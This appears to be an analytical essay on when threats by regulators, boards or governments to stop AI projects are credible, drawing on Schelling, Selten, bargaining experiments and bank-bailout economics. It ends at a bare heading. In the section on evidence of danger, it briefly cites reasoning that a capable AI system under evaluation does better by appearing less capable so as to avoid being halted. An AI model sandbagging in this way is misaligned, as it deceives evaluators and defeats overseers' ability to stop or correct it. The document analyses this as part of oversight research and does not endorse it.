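# When threats to stop an AI project are believed although stopping is costly for the overseer

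## Stop powers, threats and credibility

A stop authority is a recognised power to stop an AI project. A company's board can pause a deployment, a regulator can revoke a licence, a government can order the end of a training run, and a large customer or a treaty partner may have similar rights by agreement. The holder of a stop authority is the overseer, and the company or team whose project the overseer can stop is the developer. Stopping usually costs the overseer something too, and when that cost is high, the developer has reason to doubt that the overseer will ever do it. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, has dealt with threats like this since the 1950s, mostly in relation to wars, strikes and price wars.

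In a hypothetical case, a health regulator licenses an AI model that reads scans and sorts emergency patients in two hundred hospitals. The regulator's parent ministry uses the same model for its own staffing and drug purchasing. The developer wants to ship a major update without the safety evaluation its licence requires, and the regulator writes that it will revoke the licence if the update goes out. The law clearly allows this, and revocation would wreck the developer's business. It would also leave two hundred hospitals without a tool they have organised their shifts around, and the minister would face questions within days. The cost of stopping is everything the overseer itself would lose by carrying out the threat. Should the developer believe the regulator?

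### What a stop interrupts

Whether a threat to stop is believed depends partly on the kind of stop. Pausing a deployment interrupts the use of a finished model. This is the easiest stop to undo because the developer keeps the model and can restore the service within hours, although customers who have found a substitute may not return. The losses begin immediately, and many fall on people outside the dispute, in this case patients and hospital staff, and on the ministry as a user.

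Revoking a licence removes the developer's right to offer the model. The software still exists, but getting the licence back may take a new application or an appeal, and customers sign with other developers in the meantime. Hospitals can improvise during a pause, but after a revocation they have to replace the system, retrain staff and write off what they spent on fitting the old one into their work. The developer may lose its whole business, and the regulator may face a lawsuit.

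Halting a training run is different again, because nobody uses the model yet. Developers save copies of a partly trained model at intervals, so the computation can resume from the last copy. The lost weeks, the money spent on idle chips and any lost lead over a rival cannot be recovered. These losses fall on the developer and its investors, and on any overseer that was counting on the future model. A regulator that would not switch off a hospital's AI system might therefore readily halt the training of its successor. A government that wants the next model before a rival has it might be more willing to pause the current model than to halt that training.

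### Authority, ability and willingness

For any of these stops to work, the overseer needs legal authority, which may come from a statute, a licence condition, a contract or a company's charter. It also needs the technical ability to stop the computation, and it may have one without the other. If the hospitals run copies of the model on their own servers, revoking the licence makes further use unlawful but does not shut the copies down. An order to halt a training run achieves little if the overseer cannot find out where the run is happening.

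The remaining requirement is that the overseer be willing to stop the project, knowing what it would lose. People often describe unwillingness as inability. "We can't turn it off" may only mean that turning it off would do more harm than the speaker is prepared to accept. In the invented case, an engineer could cut the hospitals' access in minutes. The lack of a replacement makes doing so harmful, which affects the overseer's willingness. The discussion below is about willingness, and assumes the overseer has the authority and ability to stop the project except where these affect its willingness.

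### Threats, warnings, commitments and promises

The standard vocabulary comes from Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), in which "threat" has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech. A person makes a threat when he says he will respond to something the other side does with an act he would plainly prefer not to carry out when the time came. If he would want to carry it out, the declaration is a warning. Telling a trespasser that you will call the police is a warning in this sense, while telling him that you will shoot is a threat.

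The regulator's letter could be a warning or a threat, and the wording would be the same. If the regulator would rather have no model in the hospitals than an unevaluated one, the letter is a warning, and the only difficulty is getting the developer to believe something true. Schelling admitted that this can be hard enough, since outsiders cannot inspect one's preferences. If the ministry's dependence makes revocation the worse option even after the update has shipped, the letter is a threat. The regulator may still mean it when it signs. Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment* that nations have bluffed, but have also made threats sincerely and changed their minds when the moment came. The developer needs to predict what the regulator will choose on the day after the update, and the regulator's sincerity on the day of the letter is weak evidence of that.

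A credible threat is one that the other side expects the threatener to carry out if defied. The threatener can make a threat credible through a commitment, which is a step taken in advance that makes backing down impossible or damaging to the threatener. Schelling included many manoeuvres under this heading, from giving up the physical option of retreat to handing the decision to someone with different incentives. An ordinary commitment fixes what a person will do and so gains the advantage of moving first, whereas a threat fixes how that person will respond to someone else's move. Schelling added in a footnote that if the commitment comes before the announcement, it changes what the threatener wants to do, and the announcement is in effect a warning. An overseer that wants its threats to be believed therefore has reason to look for commitments that would turn them into warnings.

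Promises are harder to define. Schelling first described a promise as a commitment that the other party welcomes, then suggested that a better definition might be a commitment that the other party can enforce or release as it chooses. Many threats are useless without an accompanying promise. In one of his examples, the police cannot bring spies or conspirators forward merely by vowing to hunt them relentlessly; they must also promise immunity to those who come in. The regulator's letter likewise implies a promise that the developer will keep its licence if it does the evaluation. A developer that expects to lose the licence either way has no reason to pay for the evaluation.

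Schelling argued that a threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target. The game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had taken roughly the opposite view of plausible threats. A driver's threat to smash an old car with a new one can succeed if the other driver believes it. By the same logic, a threat cannot be too large if the target believes it, because a threat that succeeds does not have to be carried out. So the regulator's threat does not in itself fail because revocation might do more damage to the health service than to the developer, but that damage gives the developer a reason to disbelieve it.

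### Working backwards from the last move

Schelling showed why credibility was a problem but offered no general method for identifying credible threats. The German economist Reinhard Selten supplied one in 1965. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Myerson (2009) links Selten's work to Schelling's, noting that Selten had ended a 1964 paper by pointing out that the cooperative game theory of the time assumed away Schelling's questions about commitment. Theorists also commonly reduced a game to a single stage in which all players choose complete plans at once. This tends to hide the order of moves, which is what matters in a threat.

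The invented case makes a game with two moves. The developer moves first and either complies with the evaluation rule or defies it. If it complies, the game ends. If it defies, the regulator moves, and either revokes the licence or backs down. Give each ending a score for what each side loses:

- If the developer complies, it loses 2 through the expense and delay of the evaluation, and the regulator loses nothing.
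- If the developer defies and the regulator revokes, the developer loses 10 and the regulator loses 8.
- If the developer defies and the regulator backs down, the developer loses nothing and the regulator loses 3, for the embarrassment and for the risk of an unevaluated model in hospitals.

Backward induction solves such a game by starting with the last move, which here is the regulator's. Once the update has shipped, the regulator loses 8 if it revokes and 3 if it backs down, so it backs down. The developer can foresee this, so it expects to lose nothing by defying and 2 by complying, and it defies. The developer would lose 10 from revocation, but that loss does not affect the regulator's choice, so it does not make the threat credible. If the regulator lost only 2 by revoking, it would revoke, and the developer would foresee this and comply.

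An older test, the Nash equilibrium, gives a less definite answer. A set of plans, one for each player, passes if no player could do better by changing only their own. With the original numbers, "defy" paired with "back down" passes, but so does "comply" paired with "revoke if defied". In the second pair, the developer would rather lose 2 by complying than lose 10 by defying, and because the developer complies, the regulator loses nothing by planning to revoke. The flaw in this pair lies in a part of the game that the players never reach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* says that the Nash test is insensitive to what happens off the path of play, even though the players stay on that path because of what they expect would happen if they left it.

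Selten's solution was the subgame perfect equilibrium, a set of plans that forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame as well as in the whole game. A subgame is a part of the game that begins at a single decision and contains everything that could follow from it. The regulator's choice after defiance is a subgame, and there the regulator does better by backing down than by revoking, so the equilibrium that relies on the threat is not subgame perfect. In the *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 economics prize, which Selten shared, Mäler called such threats "empty" because the player has no interest in carrying them out if the situation arises.

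Gul (1997), in *A Nobel Prize for Game Theorists*, explains the idea with two brothers. The older has grabbed the younger's toy. Their parents punish any complaint by taking away all the toys and sending both boys to their room, which is the worst result for each of them. The younger threatens to complain anyway. The older realizes that his brother would gain nothing by complaining once the toy was gone for the day, so he keeps the toy. Gul also describes Selten's later, 1975 version of the test, which allows for a small chance that a player makes a mistake. Applied to the hospital case, this version shows that planning to revoke harms the regulator even when the developer means to comply. If such a developer will still ship the update by accident one time in a hundred, the regulator loses 0.08 on average by planning to revoke and 0.03 by planning to back down.

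Promises fail for the same reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a longer game in which one player ends up with 0, although another outcome would give him 4 and leave the other player no worse off. They never reach that outcome because he would take 5 at the last move, leaving the other player with a loss, and the other player foresees this. If he could bind himself not to take the 5, he would gain 4 points. The encyclopedia concludes that players in this position have to change the game by redesigning their institutions. A sterner second letter from the regulator would not change any of the payoffs in the game tree.

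Backward induction assumes that both sides know everything relevant and use it. A real developer can only guess how much disruption the minister would tolerate, so an overseer may bluff by persuading the developer that stopping would harm the overseer less than it really would. Guesswork can also lead to error, and so to a called threat, which the developer defies, forcing the overseer to carry it out or back down. Schelling noted that both sides then have an interest in undoing any commitment, because the threat has already failed and carrying it out would only hurt them both.

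### Why an unused power is hard to read

A threat that works does not have to be carried out. Schelling remarked that a successful strike may be one that never takes place, and that the more certain the response to defiance, the less likely anyone is to see it. This makes it hard to judge a stop authority from its record. When the regulator would lose 2 by revoking, the developer complies. When it would lose 8, the developer defies and the regulator backs down. The power is very strong in the first case and ineffective in the second, but the number of revocations is zero in both. The difference is in the developer's behavior, and an outsider may not be able to see that behavior or tell what the developer would have done without the threat.

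Political scientists and economists met the same problem when they asked whether the US Congress controls its regulatory agencies. *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (Weingast and Moran, 1982) argues that hearings would be just as rare under firm congressional control as under none, because an effective "club behind the door" seldom has to be used. Many observers had taken the rarity of hearings and investigations as a sign that the agencies ran themselves. The paper's evidence comes from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Between 1964 and 1976, the commission's choice of cases followed the politics of the Senate subcommittee that oversaw it. When the members' voting records were more liberal, a larger share of cases fell under newer consumer laws such as the Truth-in-Lending Act. After the 1976 election the subcommittee's membership changed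 almost completely, and its average score on a liberal lobby group's 100-point scale fell from 57 in 1977 to 26 in 1979. Public hearings and sanctions against the commission followed. On this reading, Congress used them only when the commission could not change direction fast enough.

The study is good evidence that influence can exist without visible punishment, but weaker evidence that fear of punishment produced the influence. Congress also helped determine the commission's budget and appointments. For about a decade, the commission and the subcommittee wanted much the same things, and an agency that agrees with its overseer will behave well even if the threat is empty or absent. The commission's chairman from 1977 had been chief of staff of the parent Senate committee.

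*Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* (1990), by the Australian criminologist Braithwaite, is closer to the hospital case because it deals with licences. In a study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies, he and his colleagues found a group they called "benign big guns", which had enormous powers but never or hardly ever used them. The Reserve Bank could take over banks, oil and gas regulators could stop production on a rig, and the Broadcasting Tribunal could close a station by revoking its licence. A lawyer for a consumer group described the tribunal's actual method as "regulation by raised eyebrows". Braithwaite suggests that big powers held in reserve, together with a range of milder ones, may let a regulator get its way with gentle pressure. But he also argues that an agency whose only effective power is to withdraw or suspend licences often has little credibility, because taking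 a television station off the air, for example, is so drastic that it is politically impossible for all but the most extraordinary offences. His data could not measure how well the 96 agencies achieved their goals, so they don't show whether the tribunal's informal pressure worked because it could revoke licences.

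## When carrying out the threat is worth the cost

In the hospital case, backing down would have meant accepting the risk of an unevaluated model in hospitals, along with other losses. A regulator's estimate of such a risk can change with the evidence. Treating the risk separately from the other losses gives a more general rule for when an overseer will carry out its threat.

Suppose that a developer and an overseer face each other once, with no later cases to think about. The developer either complies with a safety condition, which removes the risk, or breaches it. After a breach, the overseer can stop the project and pay the cost of stopping, C. Or it can tolerate the breach and accept a probability p of some harm H. Tolerating costs pH on average, so the overseer stops the project only if

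pH > C.

H includes harm only to the extent that the overseer cares about it or has to answer for it. A ministry may give full weight to a week of closed wards, because the minister would have to explain it, but much less to a harm that would surface years later or in another country. The stopping condition therefore predicts what an overseer will do, which may differ from what would be best for everyone.

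### The developer's critical probability

Because the developer can only guess at C, it has to estimate the probability q that a breach will lead to a stop. Let g be what it gains, compared with complying, from a breach that the overseer tolerates, and let L be what it loses, again compared with complying, from a breach that ends in a stop. Breaching brings (1 − q)g − qL on average, which is positive when

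q < g/(g + L).

The right-hand side is the developer's critical probability. In the hospital case, compared with complying, the developer was 2 better off after an unpunished breach and 8 worse off after revocation, so the critical probability was 2/(2 + 8), or 20%. So a threat can work even if the developer thinks the overseer will probably back down. A harsher stop lowers the critical probability by raising L, but it often harms the overseer more too, which makes the overseer less likely to carry it out.

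Now suppose the harm H is 100 and the developer believes that C is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 40. The developer gains g = 3 from a tolerated breach and loses L = 8 from a stopped one, so its critical probability is 3/11, about 27%. If p is 0.2, the expected harm is 20. The overseer will stop the project if C is below 20, which has a probability of 50%, so the developer complies. If p is 0.05, the expected harm is 5 and the probability of a stop is 12.5%, so the developer breaches.

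| Probability of harm | Expected harm | Probability of a stop after a breach | Developer's average gain from breaching | Developer's choice | Overseer's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 5% | 2.45 | breach | 1.95 |
| 5% | 5 | 12.5% | 1.63 | breach | 4.69 |
| 10% | 10 | 25% | 0.25 | breach | 8.75 |
| 11% | 11 | 27.5% | −0.03 | comply | 0 |
| 20% | 20 | 50% | −2.50 | comply | 0 |

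The developer switches from breaching to complying when p reaches about 10.9%. The overseer does worst when the risk is just below that point, because larger risks deter the developer and small ones do little damage. A 10% chance of a harm of 100 is serious, but the developer still breaches, and the overseer lets it go ahead three times in four. If the developer believed that C could be as high as 80, the switching point would double to about 22%, and the developer would breach even at a 20% risk.

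In this example, the developer's ignorance of C sometimes protects the overseer. At p = 0.2, half of the possible overseers would tolerate a breach, but the developer can't tell which ones, so it always complies. If C became public, the developer would breach whenever C was above 20, and the overseer's average loss would rise from 0 to 10. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) gives a similar example, in which an attacker does not know whether a defender is strong or weak. The defender's AI system can see which is true and can prove it to the attacker. It discloses strength to deter an attack, so the attacker can infer weakness when it discloses nothing. On average, the defender does worse than it would without the AI. Overseers with a low C have the same reason to disclose it, which would hurt those that stay silent.

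Work on AI governance often has to take a position on the stopping condition, even when it is about something else. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), which models where in the supply chain to impose safety standards, simply assumes strict penalties for non-compliance. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) includes a version of the condition in its model of an agreement between two countries to pause AI development. A government that catches the other cheating restarts its own development if recovering its position is worth the added cost and risk, which it is under the payoffs Gan assumes.

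*The Closing Window* (2026) grants that leaders might be unwilling to enforce an international agreement, which in extreme cases would take military force. But it argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably be worried enough to follow through. Worry raises pH in both decisions, but attacking another country's data centres could cost many times as much as restraining one's own companies, so a leader could consistently restrain those companies and still refuse to attack.

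### Evidence of danger

Better evidence changes the overseer's estimate of p. If an evaluation raises the estimate from 5% to 20%, the probability of a stop rises from 12.5% to 50%. A developer that would have breached now complies, even though the overseer's legal powers and resolve are the same. An evaluation that lowers the estimate has the opposite effect, as it should.

*The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that regulation needs to specify what evidence should trigger a stop and whose knowledge counts in making and reviewing that decision. It notes that the US Congress has enacted no federal regime for stopping AI systems. Without such rules, a developer can contest both p and the overseer's response to it.

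A developer that privately knows the risk to be 20%, while the overseer believes it to be 5%, has a reason to keep the evidence unclear. It expects to gain 1.63 by breaching now, but once the overseer knows the truth, the developer will comply and gain nothing. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) applies the same reasoning to an AI system under evaluation: if humans would halt a system they knew to be highly capable, a capable system does better by appearing less capable.

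It is less obvious what a developer with no private knowledge should want. Suppose both sides put the risk at 10%, and a test would show it to be either 0 or 20%, with equal probability. If C is spread evenly between 0 and 40, a developer that can see the result before choosing whether to breach should welcome the test, because it can breach safely after a good result and comply after a bad one. This raises its average gain from 0.25 to 1.5.

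The answer changes if the developer is confident that C lies between 15 and 40. The overseer will then never stop the project over an expected harm of 10, so without the test the developer gains 3 for certain. A bad test result would raise the probability of a stop to 20%. The developer would still breach, but its average gain across both results would fall to 1.9. So even an honest developer may resist a test when the existing evidence is well short of what would make the overseer stop the project. An overseer that understands this can treat missing evidence as a bad sign, provided it knows that the developer could have produced the evidence.

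Overseers can have their own reasons not to investigate. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) cites experiments in which people dividing money used uncertainty about the consequences as an excuse for selfish choices. A ministry that relies on a model is in a somewhat similar position, since a finding of 20% would make its tolerance hard to defend. This comparison is a guess, because the experiments involved individuals and small sums.

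### When a firm rule would do better

A developer that says "you would never revoke our licence" may be pointing out that revocation would be an overreaction, or it may be exploiting a weakness that the overseer would like to be rid of. In both cases pH is less than C once the breach has happened, so the stopping condition alone cannot distinguish them. In the second case, but not the first, the overseer would have gained by committing to revocation before the breach.

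We can compare an overseer that decides each case on its merits with one that follows a rule of stopping every breach, whatever the value of C. If developers believe the rule, but one in twenty of them still commits a breach through accident or misunderstanding, the rule costs the overseer an average of 1 per developer, since C averages 20.

- At p = 0.5%, deciding case by case costs about 0.5, because every developer breaches but the harm is unlikely. The firm rule is worse, and the threat is weak because stopping really would be wrong.
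- At p = 5%, deciding case by case costs 4.69. The firm rule is much better, although after any particular breach the overseer would usually regret having to follow it.
- At p = 20%, most developers comply without a firm rule. Only the accidental breaches remain, and judging each of them on its merits costs 0.75, a little less than stopping them all.

The middle case is an example of what economists call time inconsistency, where a plan that is best when announced is no longer best when it is time to act. The overseer would like to be the kind that always stops the project, but once a breach has happened it would like to make an exception.

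A rule that is better for the overseer can still be worse overall. At p = 2%, the overseer prefers the firm rule because it loses 1 under that rule instead of 1.95. But the rule makes developers give up 3 to avoid an expected harm of 2. If the two sides' losses count equally, the safety condition is too strict, and it makes sense to relax it.

### Do people calculate this way?

All of this assumes that the overseer decides only by comparing pH with C, and experiments give good reason to doubt that people decide this way. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, both get nothing, so the responder can stop the deal, much as an overseer can stop a project, at the cost of the amount offered. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, and a proposer who foresaw this would offer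 almost nothing.

Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first test of the ultimatum game in 1982. Proposers asked for about 65% of the money on average, far less than the theory predicts, and responders turned down some positive offers. *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) reports that proposers in the standard version offer 40 to 50% on average. Responders almost always accept such offers, but acceptance falls as offers shrink and quickly approaches zero below 20%. A proposer therefore earns most by offering 40 or 50%. The threat to reject is credible although carrying it out costs the responder money, and the responder doesn't have to state it.

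The sacrifice is small, however, since a responder who rejects 10% of the money gives up only that 10%. Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), in *Credible Threats*, varied the cost directly, in sessions with 294 participants in all. The first player could share $20 or grab an extra $10 of it, and after a grab the second player could accept what was left or punish, leaving both with nothing. When punishing cost $1, for example, the first player chose between keeping $9 and grabbing $19. The critical probability can be worked out for each version of the game, and compared with what players did when they could not send messages:

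| Cost of punishing | First player's critical probability | Share of grabs that second players punished | Share of first players who did not grab |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 53% | 65% | 68% |
| $2 | 56% | 48% | 65% |
| $3 | 59% | 38% | 35% |
| $4 | 63% | 23% | 14% |
| $5 | 67% | 8% | 8% |

Players who cared only about money would never have punished, so a model that assumes such players fails in the top rows of the table, where punishing cost least. It does much better in the lower rows. As punishment became more expensive, second players mostly stopped punishing and first players grabbed more often. First players were slightly too cautious at $2, where grabbing earned more on average. The grab also became less unfair, leaving the second player with $1 in the first version and $5 in the last, so the rising cost of punishment may not explain all of the change.

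People also pay to punish when they can't profit from the result. In an experiment Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published in 2002, members of a group could keep money or contribute it to a project that benefited the whole group. After six rounds, they played six more in which they could also pay to reduce one another's earnings. Contributions fell during the first six rounds and recovered once punishment was possible. Elster (2005) explains that players in such experiments know they won't meet the same partners again, so any improvement in a punished player's conduct benefits only third parties.

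People who are willing to punish don't always punish the right person. National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* describes later experiments in which players in Saudi Arabia, Greece and Oman were as likely to punish generous contributors as freeloaders. By the tenth round, players in Athens and Riyadh were contributing only about a third of their money. An overseer that likes to punish might similarly be harshest on a developer that reports its own problems.

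### Anger as a guarantee

Several economists have argued that this readiness to punish at a loss is useful to the people who have it. Jack Hirshleifer put the idea in the title of a paper, *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*, and Robert Frank developed it in the book *Passions Within Reason*. *Virtue is a grace* (Ridley, 1996) retells Frank's example of a farmer whose neighbour lets cattle stray into the wheat. A lawsuit would cost more than the damage, so the neighbour would know that a purely rational farmer would not sue. But if the farmer is known to fly into a rage and would sue regardless of the expense, the neighbour keeps the cattle in.

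Anger can make a costly threat believable if it is strong enough to overrule calculation and the other side expects it. *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) describes a test of the second condition. Participants in an online ultimatum game for one dollar first saw a message and a short video from the responder, who was played by a trained actress. When she demanded at least 70% of the money, a threat that was open to doubt, participants offered more if she looked angry than if her face was neutral. When she demanded 50%, which people would believe anyway, her expression made no difference.

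Anger also seems to depend on surprise. In the model that Dufwenberg and colleagues tested, a grab frustrates a second player who expected the first to share, and that player may punish it. A second player who expected the grab is not frustrated and accepts it. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling. If the same holds for overseers, an overseer that has grown used to breaches will feel little anger at a new one, so its threats will be less credible.

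Stating a threat may help by raising expectations. Allowing second players to send messages increased sharing from 41% to 58% across all versions of the game. In the basic version, players who had sent an explicit threat punished 43% of grabs, compared with 18% for those who had sent something else. Players chose their own messages, so some of that gap may be because those who intended to punish were more likely to say so.

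Agencies and boards may be less likely than individuals to carry out a costly threat in anger. In *Individual and Group Behavior in the Ultimatum Game*, Bornstein and Yaniv had three-person groups play against each other after a few minutes' discussion, partly because real negotiators are often boards or committees. In two experiments, the proposing groups asked for about 61% and 67% of the money, compared with 51% and 56% for individuals. Despite these larger demands, the responding groups rejected only one proposal in twenty, the same rate as individuals. Three groups accepted splits of 80 to 20, while the one individual who received such an offer rejected it. Four offers are very little evidence, the participants were all male students, and earlier research on a different game, the prisoner's dilemma, had found groups more aggressive than individuals. Still, the result fits the guess that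 discussion makes people think harder about what a rejection would cost them.

In a real agency, delays, legal review and changes of staff give anger time to fade. The agency also has to justify a stop with reasons a court would accept. An agency head with a well-earned reputation for temper might be an exception, but a developer can hope to outlast that person or appeal to someone above them.

Other people's anger may matter more. A minister who isn't angry about a breach may still revoke the licence because voters would be furious if it went unpunished. Their anger adds to the cost of tolerating the breach, which makes a stop more likely. For the 5% risk in the example, it would have to add about 6 before the developer complied, which is more than the expected harm of the breach itself. Public anger can also raise the cost of stopping. Patients turned away because a hospital's system is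 down know at once whom to blame, while people who might be harmed by an unevaluated model don't yet know that they will be affected.

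## Why stopping costs more once a project is under way

If the regulator had refused the licence before any hospital installed the model, no hospital would have had to turn patients away. In the examples so far, the cost of stopping was either fixed or drawn from a fixed range. In practice it usually rises as people build on a project, and how much they build depends partly on whether they expect the overseer to stop it.

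### Houses on a flood plain

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates time inconsistency with a flood plain where the government would prefer to have no houses. Once houses are there, however, it would rather pay for dams and levees than let the houses flood. If people believed the government would never build the levees, they would live elsewhere. But they know it will protect them once enough of them have moved in. So unless a law forbids building there, they build houses, and the army's engineers then build the levees.

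Suppose, using invented numbers, that living on the plain is worth 3 more to the householders than living elsewhere, that levees cost 6, and that floods would cause 10 in damage without them. Once the houses are built, the government pays 6 to prevent 10 in damage. The householders gain 3 and taxpayers lose 6, so the country is 3 worse off than if nobody had built there.

Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if, in every period, it is the best choice given what has already happened and given that the government will choose in the same way later. People look ahead, so what they do first, x₁, depends on what they expect the government to do afterwards, π₂. But by the time the government picks π₂, it takes x₁ as given and ignores the effect that expectations of π₂ had on it. This does no harm if those expectations don't affect x₁, or if x₁ doesn't affect anyone's welfare. Otherwise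 the government generally ends up with a worse result than it could have had by following a rule.

The government in this example may weigh the whole future correctly and still build the levees, because nothing makes it count how people's expectation of its policy affected their earlier decisions. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* adds that people have seen governments bail out flood victims before, so they doubt a promise that next time will be different.

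The hospital case is similar. The regulator lost 8 by revoking the licence and 3 by backing down, and part of that 8 arose because the hospitals had dismantled their old procedures for reading scans. Suppose the regulator would lose only 2 by revoking it if they had kept those procedures ready. If the hospitals expect the regulator to enforce the licence, they will keep the procedures, at some expense, and the regulator will enforce it, since 2 is less than 3. If they expect it to back down, they will save the expense, and it will back down, since 8 is more than 3, so either expectation proves correct. A single hospital can't change the outcome, because keeping its own procedures would barely reduce the regulator's loss from revocation.

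### A bad project that is worth finishing

The cost of stopping can rise just because someone has spent money on the project, even if nobody depends on it. In *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, Dewatripont and Maskin (1995) model a bank that lends to entrepreneurs without knowing whose projects are good. A good project needs one payment of 1 and finishes in one period. A poor project returns nothing unless the bank makes a second payment of 1.

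Suppose a poor project costs 2, paid in two installments of 1, and returns 1.4 when finished. No bank would knowingly fund it, since it loses 0.6. But the bank discovers that the project is poor only after making the first payment. A second payment of 1 then brings in 1.4, a gain of 0.4, so the bank pays. Entrepreneurs with poor projects foresee this and apply for loans. In the model, they get private benefits from a finished project, such as perks and reputation, but lose out if the bank cuts them off halfway, so a believable threat to do that would have kept them from applying.

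This differs from the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people carry on because they have already spent so much. The bank makes the second payment because it correctly ignores the first. Economists call the result a soft budget constraint, a term from János Kornai's work on socialist economies, where state firms ran up losses because they knew that the state would cover them. Dewatripont and Maskin showed that soft budget constraints can arise even when the lender cares only about profit, whereas most earlier explanations were political, such as the wish to avoid unemployment.

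A half-finished training run has the same structure. Suppose a run costs 2 in total and the finished model is worth 1.4 to the overseer paying for it, before counting any risk. The cost of stopping, C, is the value the overseer gives up minus the money it saves. If the model might also cause a harm of 10, the stopping condition, pH > C, means the overseer would stop the run when the probability of harm, p, exceeds C/10.

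| Share of the budget spent | Money saved by stopping | Cost of stopping | Probability of harm needed for a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | −0.6 | none |
| 25% | 1.5 | −0.1 | none |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.4 | 4% |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.9 | 9% |
| 100% | 0 | 1.4 | 14% |

Once the developer has spent 30% of the budget, stopping is no longer worthwhile on financial grounds alone, and with every further payment the overseer needs stronger evidence of danger to stop. The same happens with a good project, except that stopping costs more from the start. Much of the evidence arrives late, because nobody can fully evaluate a model before it exists, so the overseer knows least about the risk early in the run, when it is most willing to stop.

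Long contracts make this worse. If the developer must pay for its chips whether or not it uses them, halting the run saves nothing, so the cost of stopping is 1.4 from the first day, less whatever the chips can earn on other work. A regulator with no money in the run is affected by the developer's spending only if it cares about the developer's finances, so its threat to halt a run may stay credible to the end.

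After release, the cost of stopping depends more on what users have spent fitting the model into their work than on what the developer spent training it. The training budget limits how far the cost of abandoning a run can rise above its level at the start, but no such limit applies to the cost of withdrawing a model already in use.

In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, a public-spirited funder is less firm than a bank. A bank refinances a poor project only if its own return exceeds the second payment of 1. A funder that counts everyone's gains also includes the entrepreneur's private benefit, so it would make the second payment for a project that returns 0.8 to the bank and 0.3 to the entrepreneur, but the bank would not. However, nobody outside the project is harmed in this model. A ministry that counts users' benefits should also count harm to people whom the AI system might hurt, and counting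 both could make it either more or less firm.

### Too big to stop, or too many

A bank is too big to fail if its collapse would do so much damage that the government will rescue it, even after saying it wouldn't. One account in American Action Forum's *Reconsidering Too Big to Fail* traces the idea to 1984 and Continental Illinois, a US bank that had funded risky investments with unguaranteed deposits. An overseer does the equivalent of rescuing a bank when it tolerates an AI developer's breach.

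A developer can therefore gain by making others depend on its project. In the earlier example, with an expected harm of 20 and a cost of stopping anywhere between 0 and 40, the developer complied because it faced a 50% chance of a stop. If wider dependence raised the top of that range to 160, the chance would fall to 12.5%, and the developer would gain about 1.6 more on average by breaching than by complying. It would be willing to spend up to that much to create the dependence, perhaps by giving the model away to hospitals or helping them retire their old systems. An honest company makes the same offers to win customers, so an overseer can't infer the motive from them.

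Small developers can instead gain protection by taking the same risks as many others. Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007), in *Too many to fail*, point out that when only a few banks fail, the surviving banks can buy them, but when many fail together, the regulator does better by rescuing some or all of them. Banks that foresee this have a reason to take the same risks as one another, which makes them more likely to fail together. This incentive is stronger for small banks, whereas the too-big-to-fail problem mainly concerns large ones.

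Now suppose five developers each serve a fifth of the hospitals. If one skips its safety evaluation, the regulator can revoke its licence and its hospitals can move to the other four. If all five skip it, revoking every licence leaves the hospitals without a model. Revoking just one would do little to reduce the risk, because its hospitals would move to another model that had skipped the same evaluation. So a developer that would comply if it were the only one tempted may skip the evaluation if it expects its rivals to do so, even if they have no agreement.

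*Too Correlated to Fail*, a policy paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, concludes that limits on bank size can't be relied on to solve the problem, because expected bailouts also lead banks to make similar investments. Splitting up a dominant AI developer might likewise fail to make a threat to stop credible if its successors all used the same training methods or relied on the same untested safeguard. The split would help with faults that affect only one successor.

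### How the loss reaches the overseer

The losses from stopping a project affect the credibility of a threat to stop it only if the overseer bears them. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) observe in *Who Can Say No?* that governments regulate AI companies they also depend on for their own operations and, in some cases, for investment and taxes.

Public services are the most direct channel. In the hospital case, the ministry behind the regulator relies on the model too.

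When a project is funded by investment and credit, the loss from stopping it spreads to people who may never use the model. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that in the eleven months to August 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion. Many of these agreements commit the company for years. If Anthropic could not pay, its suppliers and anyone who had lent to them would bear the loss. Pausing one model would hardly threaten payments on this scale, but an order that led lenders to expect many more stops might, and a finance ministry would have reason to oppose such an order.

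The number of shareholders is growing too. Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) reports that Anthropic went public in November 2026 and that its founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Other investors can't outvote the founders, but those who would lose money from a stop can complain to the government that ordered it, and many vote in its elections.

Growth and tax revenue probably matter more to a state or a city than to a national government, because a single company makes up a larger share of a smaller economy. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, signed a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) which records that the company generates thousands of jobs and over a billion dollars a year in economic benefit for California. The Attorney General also supervises the state's charities, including the one that controls OpenAI.

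An overseer may also own shares in the developer. The American Bazaar's *OpenAI discusses 5% government stake ahead of planned IPO* (2026) reported that OpenAI was exploring a 5% stake for the US government. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, that stake would be worth $50 billion, and the government would lose $10 billion on paper if a stop cut the company's value by a fifth. The loss would be small next to federal revenue, but it might embarrass officials who had promised the public a share of the profits.

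### The OpenAI Foundation

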